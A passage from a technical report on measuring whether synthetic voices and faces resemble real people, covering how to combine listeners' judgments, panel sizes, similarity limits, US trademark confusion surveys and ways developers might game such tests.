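The method treats agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy. If most judges make the same mistake, it will rate them as accurate and discount the one who is right. In a likeness test, suppose a fifth of the judges know an actor's voice and hear it in many clips, while the rest hear nobody they recognize. The method may classify that fifth as unreliable, even though the developer needs their judgments most.

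Giving more weight to confident judges doesn't look promising either. *Face matching as a majority* (Kramer and Javorková, 2024) compared several methods of combining answers on three tests in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. A simple majority did best, and weighting the answers by confidence didn't help. Choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than the group expects, made accuracy considerably worse.

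For a likeness test, this report proposes using attention checks to remove careless judges, then counting everyone else equally. In the example, the result would be "60% answered 'same'" rather than just "same".

### Does discussion help?

Juries combine their judgments by talking. *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts – Part III* (Bali, Basu and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works for voices. The study put Australian listeners, many of them students, into 23 groups of 5 to 12. Over a video call, each group heard 12 of the 61 pairs from the earlier test of individual listeners. Members first entered a likelihood ratio alone, then discussed the pair until they had a number everyone could accept. The rules barred averaging and simple majority votes.

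The median group had a Cllr of about 0.68, with a range of 0.38 to 1.18 (lower is better, and 1 means no useful information). The forensic system E3FS3 scored 0.60 on the same pairs, better than 18 of the 23 groups. The groups did much better than their members did alone. They also did better than the geometric mean of their members' individual answers. This surprised the researchers, because an earlier study had found that average estimates became less accurate when people could see one another's estimates.

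One possible explanation is that averaging made the answers too cautious. If half the members enter 10 and the other half enter 1/8, the geometric mean is only about 1.1. Cllr penalises caution even when the answer is right. A panel whose average favours the correct answer for every pair, but only by a factor of 1.2, would have a Cllr of log₂(1 + 1/1.2), or 0.87. A panel that always favours the correct answer by a factor of 3 would score 0.42.

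The averages in the experiment were closer to 1 than the consensus answers were. Calibration might have corrected this, but the researchers were studying juries, whose answers nobody can calibrate. Their result therefore doesn't show that people heard more accurately after talking. Research on faces also gives reason to doubt that talking improves accuracy. In *Wisdom of the social versus non-social crowd in face identification*, Jeckeln, Hahn and colleagues (2018) found that pairs of people who worked together performed about as well as pairs whose separate ratings were averaged.

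The comparison with E3FS3 has limits too. Bali and colleagues wanted 12 people in each group, but only one group reached that size. Group size had no apparent effect on the results, though 23 groups were enough to reveal only a large effect. The researchers also chose the 12 pairs to cover E3FS3's range of results evenly, which overrepresented the pairs on which it did badly. With 12 pairs picked at random, its Cllr would most often have been about 0.41 instead of 0.60.

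However, the groups look better if one just counts errors. Some groups answered 1, meaning no opinion, for some pairs. If those answers count as errors, the system made fewer errors than 13 of the groups. If they don't, it made fewer errors than only 10 of the groups, and three groups made none. With 12 pairs, a single error changes the error rate by about 8 percentage points.

Discussion causes a more basic problem in a likeness test, because once one person names an actor, the others can no longer report whether they would have thought of that actor themselves. A group of eight then supplies one independent observation instead of eight. Discussion is also slow, since the groups had sessions of up to an hour and 45 minutes for 12 pairs. A red team should therefore record every answer before the judges talk. Discussion afterwards can still be useful, for instance if several people realise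 that the laugh reminded them of the actor.

### Averaging with calibration

Calibrated averages of listeners' judgments have beaten software in at least one experiment. Park, Afshan and colleagues (2019), in *Target and Non-Target Speaker Discrimination by Humans and Machines*, recorded 50 women reading sentences in a soundproofed booth and made 1,275 pairs of clips, each under two seconds long. For each pair, five listeners judged whether the speaker was the same and said how sure they were. The researchers put the answers on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged them and converted the averages into likelihood ratios. The listeners' Cllr, an error measure on which lower is better, was 0.425, compared with 0.737 for the better of two automatic systems.

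This doesn't contradict the results for E3FS3, because Park and colleagues' systems used an older way of representing voices, and clips of under two seconds contain little information for software to use. Their recordings were also clean, whereas Bali and colleagues played 15 seconds of poor-quality sound. The lower Cllr from averaging (0.425, compared with 0.68 from discussion) is therefore not evidence that averaging works better. Park and colleagues also calibrated and tested on the same pairs, which makes both listeners and software look better than they are. The effect is probably small, because the calibration formula has only two adjustable numbers.

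The best result came when Park and colleagues combined the listeners' averages with the scores of the better software system, which lowered Cllr to 0.355. Yet in Basu and colleagues' earlier study of individual listeners, nobody who saw the forensic system's answer first did better than the system alone. Park and colleagues' listeners never saw the software's scores, so their answers still contained information the software had missed. A tester who wants to use both should collect the listeners' judgments and the software's scores separately, then combine them.

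Calibration requires known answers, which a tester has for genuine recordings but not for a candidate voice that may remind people of an actor. The tester can still calibrate one panel against another. If a cheap online panel names actors half as often as a carefully recruited sample of the public does, across many voices, the tester can correct the online panel's later results. The correction should be based on voices similar to the candidate, since the ratio may differ for other types of voice.

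### Why shared mistakes survive

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, Tangen, Kent and Searston (2020) showed the same 48 pairs of fingerprints to 36 professional examiners and 36 novices, then simulated group decisions by majority vote. The table shows the results when participants had unlimited time.

| | Missed matches, one person | Missed matches, three people | False alarms, one person | False alarms, three people |
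|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15% | 4% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Novices | 24% | 21% | 60% | 71% |

(The original paper gave the last figure as 79%, which Tangen, Kent and Searston (2023), in *Correction*, changed to 71%.)

Only three experts and three novices saw each pair without a time limit, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But simple arithmetic explains why voting made the novices worse. If each of three people has a 60% chance of a false alarm, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them raise one is

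0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 65%.

With 35 such people, it would be about 89%. Majority voting reduces error rates that are below 50% and increases those that are above it.

When participants had only 20 seconds, individual novices and groups of 35 both raised false alarms for 50% of the non-matching pairs. We would expect this if most novices misjudged some pairs and few misjudged others. Suppose 90% of novices misjudge each pair in one half of the set, and 10% misjudge each pair in the other half. The average novice is wrong half the time. A large group is also wrong half the time, because it misjudges every pair in the first half and none in the second.

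Voices show the same pattern. In Tang and Groh's study, 31% of listeners' answers were wrong for pairs of genuine recordings of the same person. If each answer had carried an independent 31% chance of being wrong, the majority of the roughly 40 answers per pair would have been wrong for fewer than 1% of these pairs. The majority was actually wrong for 17% of them.

A judge's error has a part shared with the other judges and a part that is the judge's own. If the individual parts have a standard deviation of s, averaging n independent judges reduces this to s / √n but leaves the shared part unchanged. Averaging nine judges cuts the standard deviation of the individual part to a third, and averaging 900 cuts it to a thirtieth. Discussion may not remove the shared part either. Bali and colleagues found that likelihood ratios were typically about 40% lower than the system's, a lean towards "different",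 and that the lean was similar for individuals, averages and consensus answers.

Face matching shows the limit of combining judgments. White, Burton and colleagues (2013) found in *Crowd effects in unfamiliar face matching* that individuals were right about 90% of the time on a standard test, while the majority answer from groups of 32 was right 99% of the time. On a harder set of photographs, the researchers averaged ratings of similarity instead. Accuracy rose quickly at first but levelled off well short of perfect at about ten raters, because people consistently saw some photographs of two different people as more alike than some photographs of the same person.

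Changing the question improved accuracy more than adding people did. White and colleagues asked another group how likely it was that the photographs showed the same person. They measured accuracy as the chance that a random matching pair gets a higher rating than a random pair showing different people. Two people answering this question scored 0.88, close to the 0.89 for eight people rating similarity, and eight people answering it scored 0.97. A likeness test may have good reason to ask about similarity, but adding people to the panel can't make those ratings good evidence about identity.

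A likeness test should record mistakes that the public would also make. Mistakes are harmful when the panel shares them but the public doesn't. If every judge has read about the dispute, or listens on better headphones than customers will use, recruiting 1,000 more people like them will only make the wrong figure look more precise. A smaller panel from a different source would be more informative.

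### How many judges are enough?

Tang and Groh's data allow a rough answer. With about 10 answers for each pair of a real recording and a clone of the same speaker, the reliability of the share answering "same" was 0.58. The Spearman-Brown formula, rearranged, gives the number of times larger a panel must be to reach a chosen reliability:

k = target × (1 − current) / (current × (1 − target)).

For a target of 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.42 / (0.58 × 0.1), or about 6.5, so each pair would need about 65 judges. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 29 judges, and 0.95 would take about 138, more than twice as many as 0.9.

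The other kinds of pair lead to similar numbers:

| Pair | Answers per pair | Reliability | Judges needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate real recordings of one person | 40 | 0.87 | 54 |
| Real recording and clone of the same person | 10 | 0.58 | 65 |
| Real recordings of two similar people | 39 | 0.85 | 62 |
| Real recording and clone of someone else | 10 | 0.52 | 83 |

Reliability, however, measures how consistently a panel ranks different pairs. A developer with one candidate voice may care more about the share of judges who name the actor. If 40% of a panel of 65 do, the margin of error is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The developer would need about 92 judges to reduce it to 10 points and about 370 to reduce it to 5. A panel of 65 can therefore rank several candidate voices fairly dependably, but it is too small to distinguish a voice that 35% of people would identify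 as the actor's from one that 45% would.

These calculations assume that the judges are different people. Asking the same person again is cheaper, and it improves accuracy when there is a correct answer. In *Wisdom of the inner crowd benefits both face and voice matching*, Kramer, Flanagan and colleagues (2023) gave 47 volunteers a voice-matching test twice. Averaging a person's two answers to each pair was more accurate than using one, and about as accurate as averaging the answers of two people. In *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, Carragher and Hancock (2026) used larger samples, though with faces, and found that repeated answers from one person helped but answers from different people helped more.

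Averaging one person's repeated answers removes momentary slips but not that person's habits. In a likeness test, repeated answers are useful for checking consistency, as proposed earlier, but they don't count as extra judges because they all come from one member of the audience.

Even a large panel may depend on a few people. The 10 most active of Tang and Groh's 1,290 listeners gave 30% of all the answers, the top 20 gave 46% and the top 100 gave 77%. Applied to these listeners, the formula for the number of plausible voices in a police line-up, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives at most about 78. An average over all the answers is therefore about as exposed to individual habits as an average from 78 equally active people. The study's ranking of speech models stayed the same without the 20 most active listeners. But a red team that estimates the share of the public who hear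 an actor should limit how many answers each judge can give, or average each judge's answers before averaging across judges.

### Disagreement that an average hides

If 80% of a radio presenter's regular audience recognise the presenter in a candidate voice, but only 10% of other people do, the combined figure depends on whom the tester recruited.

| Regular listeners in a panel of 100 | Share who recognise the presenter |
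|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 45% |
| 90 | 73% |

All three figures are correct for the panel that produced them, but none describes either group. Weighting the groups by their share of the population doesn't solve the problem. If regular listeners are 2% of the population, the weighted figure is 11.4%, almost the same as if the presenter had no audience. Yet the presenter's living depends on those listeners, and four out of five of them recognise the voice.

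People who rate text and images for AI safety also disagree in ways that depend on who they are. DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues released in 2023, contains chatbot conversations that many people rated for safety. It includes the individual ratings and the raters' demographic details, so researchers can compare groups and test different ways of combining the votes. DIVE, which Rastogi, Teh and colleagues released in 2025, is a similar dataset for AI-generated images and covers 1,000 prompts. In DIVE, demographic groups differed in what they saw as harmful, by amounts that depended on the content.

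For voices, grouping listeners by whether they know the target person's voice is probably more important than grouping them by age or gender, and their accent and hearing may matter too. But demographic gaps in a panel can still matter. Only six of the 1,258 listeners who completed Tang and Groh's questionnaire were 65 or older, so a panel like that could provide almost no evidence about how a presenter's mostly retired fans would judge the presenter's voice.

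An average can also hide how opinions vary within a group. A mean similarity of 4 on a scale from 1 to 7 could come from judges who all answered 4, or from a panel split evenly between 1 and 7. Or suppose 100 judges each hear ten clips of a candidate voice and name the actor in 30% of their answers. If 30 of them name the actor every time and the other 70 never do, the voice consistently reminds a minority of the actor. If all 100 name the actor for the same three clips, the developer should look for what those clips have in common, such as a whispered or sarcastic delivery.

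### Reporting results by group

The proposal here is to publish the whole distribution of answers, followed by the result for each group that matters, with the number of judges and a margin of error. For the radio presenter, with 90 people in each group, a report might contain this table:

| Group | Recognised the presenter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regular listeners | 72 of 90 (80%) | 71% to 87% |
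| Other members of the public | 9 of 90 (10%) | 5% to 18% |

The report should give the same figures for the control voices. If it also includes a combined percentage, it should state which population the percentage describes and how the tester weighted the groups.

The main objection is that small groups produce noisy figures. Suppose a tester divides 90 judges by age and gender into six groups of 15, each drawn from a population in which 40% would hear the actor. If 6 of the 15 people in one group do, the 95% interval runs from about 20% to 64%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups would be about 32 percentage points on average, by chance alone. A developer could therefore announce that older women are especially sensitive to the likeness when there is no difference, or dismiss a complaint by pointing to the group with the lowest figure.

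Statisticians often move each small group's figure towards the overall average, which reduces false discoveries when the groups are broadly alike. For example, if 12 of 15 people in one group (80%) hear the actor, compared with 40% overall, the adjusted figure might be 60%. But if those 15 people are the only judges who know the actor's voice, the tester had good reason to expect the difference, and the adjustment would remove half of it.

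A better solution is to choose a few groups before the test and recruit enough people for each. Familiar and unfamiliar listeners should always be separate groups. The tester can add another group for a specific reason, such as a product for children or a target person who is famous in only one country. A margin of 10 points would take about 90 to 100 people per group, so two groups would need nearly 200. Results for any other groups are best treated as leads for a new test with new judges.

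Sometimes 90 suitable people don't exist. A private individual may have only 20 close friends and colleagues. If 16 of them recognise the person in a synthetic voice, the margin of error for a hypothetical larger group matters little, because those 20 people are most of the audience that could ever recognise the voice. The tester should report "16 of 20" and say how many of the person's acquaintances took part. Adding a public panel of 480 strangers who recognise nobody would make the average more precise, but it would also lower it to 3.2% and hide how many of the person's acquaintances recognised the voice.

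## How similar is too similar?

A listening test can show that 30% of an actor's fans hear the actor in a synthetic voice, but not whether 30% is too many. When Tang and Groh blended voices, the share of listeners who matched a blend to one person rose gradually with that person's contribution, with no natural cutoff. A developer therefore has to choose a threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

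### Weighing two mistakes

Blocking an innocent voice is a false alarm, and releasing an imitation is a miss. Let C_fa be the cost of a false alarm, C_miss the cost of a miss, and p the probability, given all the evidence, that the voice has a harmful likeness. Blocking then costs (1 − p) × C_fa on average, and releasing costs p × C_miss. The developer should block when releasing costs at least as much:

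p × C_miss ≥ (1 − p) × C_fa,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_fa / (C_fa + C_miss).

If a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the limit is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. At that limit the developer will block some voices that are probably harmless, because even a rare miss does much more damage.

The same rule determines how strong the evidence has to be. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. If about one voice in 100 has a harmful likeness, the prior odds are 1 to 99, and the evidence has to raise them elevenfold (99 / 9 = 11) to reach 1 to 9. The table gives the likelihood ratio needed to block for other thresholds and prior odds.

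| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Block at | Ratio needed, prior odds 1 to 99 | Ratio needed, prior odds 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99 | 9 |
| 9 | 10% | 11 | 1 |
| 99 | 1% | 1 | 1/11 |

In the bottom right corner, the developer should block unless the evidence favours "no harmful likeness" over "harmful likeness" by more than 11 to 1. A forensic laboratory's ratio can't replace these ratios, because it measures how strongly the evidence favours one speaker over two, not how strongly it favours a harmful likeness over none.

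The limit should reflect the costs to everyone, not just the developer. The developer pays to replace a blocked voice, but most of the harm from a miss falls on the person imitated. If a miss is nine times as costly overall as a false alarm, but only one in five people whose voices are imitated sues and recovers the loss, a developer that counts only its own costs would treat a miss as 1.8 times as costly and block at 36% instead of 10%. Punitive damages have the opposite effect. If replacing a finished voice costs $100,000, the $375,000 that Tom Waits won in compensation implies a limit of 21%, and adding his $2 million in punitive damages lowers it to 4%.

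The formula treats a likeness as either harmful or harmless, whereas a test measures the share of people who hear it. To connect the two, a developer can estimate the share at which the harm equals the cost of replacing the voice:

break-even share = replacement cost / (audience × harm per listener who hears the target).

If the replacement cost is $100,000, the audience is one million and the harm is $1 per listener, the break-even share is 10%. With ten million listeners, it is 1%. Dividing the target person's usual licence fee by the audience it covers gives a rough estimate of the harm per listener, which nobody knows precisely.

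### Four kinds of limit

No accepted standard says what form the limit should take. A developer has at least four options, illustrated here with invented numbers.

| Limit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed recognition rate | Block if over 25% of familiar listeners name the target | Ignores how often they name the target for any voice of that type |
| Excess over control voices | Block if listeners name the target over 15 points more often for the candidate than for the controls | Depends on the choice of controls |
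| Rank among similar voices | Block if the candidate is closer to the target than 99% of voices of its type | Fails one voice in 100, however weak the likeness |
| Natural confusion | Block if listeners confuse the candidate with the target more often than they confuse 90% of unrelated pairs of people | Lets many deliberate copies through |

A fixed limit on the share of listeners who hear two voices as the same speaker is the simplest rule to state, but it can wrongly fail a voice that isn't a copy. *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (Kato, 2026) describes a study of 798 regular viewers of a VTuber, a performer who appears as an animated character. When these viewers compared the performer's voice with someone else's, 56% answered that the speaker was the same, so the other person's voice would have failed a fixed limit of 50%. The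 study used one performer and a single trial per condition, so the percentage is a poor guide to other voices.

Fixed cutoffs have a similar problem in software. Kato's own experiment used recordings of 1,168 Japanese professional voice actors. With a general-purpose English speaker model, a single cutoff missed 32% of one system's clones of the actors. It also falsely linked about half of the clones of people not on the list to an actor who was. Raising the cutoff would reduce the false links but increase the misses. Much of the problem comes from the length of the list. If the comparisons were independent, a false match rate of about 6 in 10,000 would be enough to link half of the outsiders to somebody. A model trained on voice actors cut the false links to between 1.5% and 10%. Kato still recommends letting the software abstain on hard cases and pass them to a person.

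A rank does not measure how similar the closest voice is. Professional voices are close together in Kato's data, so an actor's nearest neighbour may be hard to tell apart from the actor, while the nearest neighbour of someone with a very unusual voice may sound nothing like them.

Natural confusion sets a very loose limit when strangers compare recordings, even though it seems fair to hold synthetic voices to no stricter a standard than the human soundalikes people already live with. For 11.5% of Tang and Groh's pairs of unrelated speakers, most listeners answered "same", so a limit that cleared 90% of such pairs would have to allow more than 50% "same" answers. About 42% of the clones in the same study would also pass, because half of their listeners or fewer answered "same" when comparing them with the person they copied. The 42% is approximate because each clone had only about ten answers,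 but a limit that lets through roughly two in five deliberate copies offers little protection.

The excess over controls is the best main measure because it subtracts the rate at which listeners would name the star anyway. It can fail when the star's voice has become the model for a whole type of voice. If 45% of listeners who know the star name the star for the candidate and 40% do for the controls, the excess is only 5 points, but nearly half of these listeners hear the star in the candidate. The controls may be imitations too, even if nobody intended them to be. The proposal here is to base the limit on the excess and to re-examine the controls whenever the candidate's own rate is above 40%.

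### How US courts treat confusion surveys

For decades, courts in trademark cases have been deciding how many confused people are too many. A company can stop a rival from using a name or design that is likely to confuse customers about who makes or sponsors a product, and it often offers a survey as evidence. These cases don't bind a court deciding a voice claim under state law, but Waits's false endorsement claim came under the same federal statute as the trademark cases.

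*Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025) advises US judges that a survey meant to show that something caused a belief needs a control group. If 40% of people who see an advertisement believe a false claim, and 8% of people who see a version without the claim also do, the advertisement accounts for the 32-point difference. In one trademark case, 51.9% of the test group and 26.5% of the control group were confused, leaving a "net" confusion of 25.4%. Courts have discounted or excluded surveys that had no control group.

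A poor control can distort the result in either direction. Diamond and colleagues recommend a control that matches the disputed product as closely as possible except for the feature in dispute. The intellectual-property blog Written Description (2019) describes a dispute over food bars called "South Beach", the name of a well-known diet. The survey's designers kept the bar and its packaging the same but changed the name to "Solutions", so any difference in confusion had to come from the name. A likeness test needs several control voices because a voice has no label that can be swapped in this way.

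Courts say that no survey percentage is decisive. According to Written Description, the lawyer David Bernstein argued in a talk that the threshold is about 15% in practice. One source of that figure is a 1976 case about a restaurant called Sign of the Beefeater. A survey found that 15% of people thought the distiller of Beefeater gin sponsored the restaurant. The trial judge considered this too few, but the appeals court refused to call 15% small.

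Bernstein pointed out that many of the decisions behind the 15% came before surveys routinely used controls, so they count "gross" confusion, including people who would have been confused anyway. Subtracting the control group's confusion can change the outcome. In a 2013 appeal between two sellers of contact lenses, about 19% of the test groups saw a connection between the companies, but so did 12% of the control group. The gross figure passes 15%, but the court relied on the net figure of 7.4% and found it too low to support the claim.

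A higher percentage doesn't make a bad survey reliable. In *Viacom International v. IJR Capital Investments*, Judge Owen (2018) upheld a ruling against a company that planned to open restaurants called The Krusty Krab, the name of a fictional restaurant in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. She also reviewed how the same court had treated earlier surveys.

| Dispute | Share confused | What the court made of it |
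|---|---|---|
| Exxon and "Texon" | 15% and 23% | Strong evidence |
| The Krusty Krab | 30% | Accepted, despite flaws |
| Two vacuum cleaner businesses | 57% | Dismissed |
| Domino sugar and Domino's Pizza | 71% | Dismissed |

The two dismissed surveys had questioned only the kind of people who bought the complaining company's products. One had also suggested a connection between the names, and the other had asked whether "Domino's Pizza" brought anything else to mind. If a claim is about ordinary consumers, a likeness test that recruits only an actor's fans could face the same objection, which is another reason to report results for familiar and unfamiliar listeners separately.

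Owen also thought that one question in the Krusty Krab survey, which asked whether the restaurant was connected with any other company, invited word association. Courts give word association little weight because being reminded of something is different from being confused about it. A court might say the same of open naming, where listeners name an actor after hearing a voice. Answers to the follow-up questions about whether the actor made the recordings, and agreed to their use, would then be more useful than the names.

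The law professor Barton Beebe raised a different criticism at the event where Bernstein spoke. When a name confuses 15% of people, some of the other 85% may find it useful or enjoyable, so banning it protects the minority but makes the majority worse off. The cost formula can account for this by including in C_fa the value of a voice to people who don't recognize anyone in it.

Surveys also have critics in Britain, where courts have become more sceptical of them. Another professor at the event, Graeme Dinwoodie, replied that judges without surveys may rely on their own impressions instead. Beebe recalled a judge who apparently walked around the courthouse asking teenage girls whether *Seventeen* magazine was behind a brand of girdles called "Miss Seventeen". A developer who informally asks colleagues whether a voice sounds like an actor is using much the same method.

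### Two hundred listeners and a 15-point limit

Suppose 200 familiar listeners hear a candidate voice, and 60 of them (30%) name the target person. Another 200 each hear one of several control voices, and 20 of them (10%) name the same person. The excess is 20 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 200) = 0.039,

so the 95% interval is 20 points plus or minus 7.6, or from about 12 to 28.

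If the limit is 15 points, the candidate looks too similar, but the interval includes values on both sides. The decision therefore depends on who has to prove what:

- If the target person must show with 95% confidence that the excess is above 15 points, the claim fails, because the true figure could be as low as 12.
- If the developer must show with the same confidence that the excess is below 15 points, the voice fails, because the true figure could be as high as 28.
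- If the question is which is more likely, the target person wins. With no other evidence, the chance that the true excess is above 15 points is about 90%.

If the rates stayed at 30% and 10%, increasing each group to about 460 listeners would raise the lower end of the interval to 15 percentage points.

More listeners won't make up for having too few control voices. The interval above covers only chance differences between listeners. Suppose the rate at which people name the target also varies between control voices, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The interval hardly changes with eight control voices, but it widens to about 8 to 32 with only one, because that voice might happen to be unusually like or unlike the target.

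### Release, test further or block

Under the rule proposed here, the developer releases the voice if the whole interval is below the limit, blocks it if the whole interval is above, and otherwise tests further. With 200 listeners in each group, a 15-point limit and 20 namings for the controls, the rule works out as follows.

| Namings for the candidate, out of 200 | Excess at the boundary (95% interval) | Decision |
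|---|---|---|
| 36 or fewer | 8 points (1 to 15) | Release |
| 37 to 65 | | Test further |
| 66 or more | 23 points (15 to 31) | Block |

The middle zone is wide, but testing again is usually cheap compared with either mistake. Suppose a false alarm costs $100,000, a miss costs $900,000, and a test that is always right costs $20,000. On average, releasing the voice now costs more than the test if the probability of a harmful likeness is above 2.2%, and blocking it now costs more if the probability is below 80%. The developer should therefore pay for the test when the probability is between 2.2% and 80%. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the range in which testing is worth the money is narrower.

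Testing has to end at some point, so the developer should allow one more round, with a larger panel of new listeners, and then use the cost formula to decide. The burden of proof then depends on how bad each kind of error is, not on who argues harder. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should block the voice unless the chance that its true excess is above the limit is below 10%.

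Before hearing from any listeners, the developer should write down the limit, the question, the kind of listener, the controls, the size of each panel and what happens after the second round. Otherwise it could choose a limit of 25 points after seeing an excess of 20, or keep testing until it gets a pass. A voice whose true excess is exactly 15 points has about a 2.5% chance of getting "release" in any one test, but about a 22% chance of getting it at least once in ten tests.

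**Fraud.** A limit of 15 points would be far too high for a service that criminals could use to impersonate relatives or bank customers. The test should measure how often people accept a false claim of identity, as proposed earlier, with a limit of perhaps 5 points above the rate for control voices making the same claim. This stricter limit requires a larger panel. Even if the candidate and control voices are both accepted exactly 10% of the time, each group needs about 280 people for the upper end of the confidence interval on the difference to be as low as 5 points.

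Coincidence is less plausible if a company tried to hire an actor and then released a voice that fans mistake for the actor's. If the prior odds rise from 1:99 to 1:9, the likelihood ratio needed to block falls from 11 to 1. A limit of 10 points would be reasonable here. The candidate in the example would then fail immediately, because its whole interval, 12 to 28, is above 10.

Courts also give weight to intent. In an empirical study of trademark decisions, Beebe found that a finding of bad faith settled cases even in courts that had declared intent irrelevant. Owen wrote that an intent to confuse can be enough to infer likely confusion, but that knowing about the other company's name doesn't alone prove that intent. Approaching an actor doesn't prove it either. OpenAI says it had hired Sky's actress before Altman first contacted Johansson. Johansson's case would still get the 10-point limit,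 because the approach shows that the company had reason to check. Greene's would get the ordinary limit on present evidence, since he says in his complaint, *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), that Google never approached him.

If a stricter limit on similarity applies only after a developer has asked a person for permission, it could discourage companies from asking. The limit should also apply when a casting brief, a reference recording or a prompt shows that the developer had the person in mind, so that a company that wants an imitation gains no advantage by not asking.

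### Actors who naturally sound like a star

An actor may have sounded like a star since adolescence without imitating anyone. If developers refuse to use such voices, the actor loses work because of somebody else's fame. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) warns that even a convincing resemblance doesn't prove whose voice it is. Kato describes a possible lawsuit in which a company licenses one actor's voice and clones it with consent, and an unrelated actor sues because the clone happens to sound similar.

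A poorly chosen limit could rule out nearly all actors. Suppose a developer compares each actor with 20 stars of the same sex, age and accent, and rejects the actor if most listeners answer "same" for any of them. At the 11.5% chance per pair from Tang and Groh's study, about 91% of actors would fail if the comparisons were independent. Open naming by familiar listeners should reject far fewer, because the listeners say whom the voice brings to mind instead of judging whether two clips could come from one person, though some actors who naturally sound like a star will still fail.

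The developer can reduce the damage by including the actor's loss in C_fa, the cost of a false alarm. If that raises C_fa from 1 to 3 while the cost of a miss stays at 9, the limit rises from 10% to 25%. The contract can also guarantee the actor's full fee if the developer blocks the voice, so that the developer bears the risk of its own casting.

The tester can also look for the source of the likeness by playing ordinary recordings of the hired actor, made before the job, to listeners who know the star's voice. If 28% name the star for those recordings and 30% do for the synthetic voice, the actor naturally sounds like the star. If only 8% name the star for the ordinary recordings, the director's instructions or the software probably created the likeness, and the developer can undo it and keep the actor. Ula Hedwig's recording for Ford might well have shown such a gap when compared with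 her normal singing, because the agency had told her to sound like Bette Midler.

When the actor naturally resembles the star, the developer can try a different delivery or, if the actor agrees, credit them publicly. Fans will still think of the star, but the credit may stop them from believing that the star took part. The tester should measure whether it does with the credit displayed as users will see it, since many people never open the cast page.

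None of this removes the conflict entirely. If a third of a star's fans mistake another actor's voice for the star's, either the star puts up with the mistake or the other actor gives up the job. The other actor's claim is strongest for ordinary work under their own name, such as narrating an audiobook, where the limits proposed here don't apply. There is much more reason to protect the star when millions of people hear the voice every day with no name attached.

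### Tuning a voice to the limit

Once developers know that the limit is 15 points, some will adjust a voice until it scores 14. If the limit reflects the real consequences, a developer who changes a voice until fewer people hear the actor in it has served the limit's purpose. Adjusting the voice becomes a problem when it lowers the score without making the voice sound less like the actor.

A developer that tests many versions of a voice can get one to pass by luck. Suppose it makes 20 versions, all with a true excess of 20 points, and tests each on two groups of 200 listeners. If a version passes whenever its measured excess is below 15 points, each has about a 10% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is about 87%. The three-zone rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit, which reduces the chance that at least one passes to about 2%. The developer should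 also disclose how many versions it tested and run the final test on new listeners.

A developer could also make the voice less recognisable only in the clips it expects to use in the test. It might flatten the delivery of news and weather but leave the actor's laugh intact for casual conversation. An outside tester can prevent this by choosing the scripts and speaking styles after the developer has frozen the voice, and keeping them secret until the test is over. The tester should also choose the controls, so that the developer can't lower the excess by picking controls that sound like the star.

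A test is harder to keep secret when the product changes every few months, because each test reveals something about the next. The tester can draw new scripts from a large pool each time and, after release, repeat part of the test on clips from ordinary use. If a voice passed with an excess of 8 points and familiar listeners now produce an excess of 20, the developer should treat it as a new candidate and apply the rule again.

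## Do the methods carry over to faces, music and apparent age?

Viewers may recognise an actor in a generated video, listeners may hear a famous singer in a generated song, and users may think a product's adult voice belongs to a child. These harms also depend on perception, but results for voice likeness can't simply be applied to them. For each one, a tester needs to know whether a correct answer exists, how accurate people are, whether experts do better and what software adds to human judgment.

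### Faces in real photographs

With real photographs, a tester can know who is in the picture. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave people 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of one person and 8 of two different people. The researchers chose pairs that had fooled people or older software. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). Accuracy is the chance that a random same-person pair gets a higher rating than a random different-person pair, so guessing would score 0.5.

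| Group | People | Median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make faster comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, people with exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |

Each of the 12 same-person pairs can be compared with each of the 8 different-person pairs, which gives 96 comparisons. The median examiner ordered about 89 of these correctly, and the median student about 65.

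The students answered in one session while everyone else had three months, which may explain part of the gap. But the fingerprint examiners also had three months and did much worse than the facial examiners, so skill with faces seems to matter. The facial examiners also rarely made confident mistakes. They gave the top "same person" rating in about 4 of their 456 judgments of different-person pairs (0.9%).

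A job title doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Each group of face specialists included someone who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The ranking of the groups may also vary between studies. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97% on a similar test, compared with 90% for examiners and 82% for students, but the difference between the super-recognisers and the examiners could easily have been due to chance.

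The oldest face recognition algorithm Phillips and colleagues tested, from 2015, scored 0.68, the same as the students, and the newest, from 2017, scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the 2017 algorithm's scores worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings.

Forensic examiners can be the wrong judges for a likeness test. An examiner may see that a generated face in an advertisement has the wrong ears and correctly conclude that it isn't the actor's, while most fans scrolling past think it is. The judges should be people who know the actor's face, whether or not they are good at comparing strangers' faces.

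The examiners' way of answering is still worth copying. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022) found in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* that examiners used all seven points of the scale and agreed with each other more than super-recognisers did. The super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. A red team can define every point on its scale in words, as Phillips and colleagues did, and let judges practise on real photographs.

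### Real people in generated images

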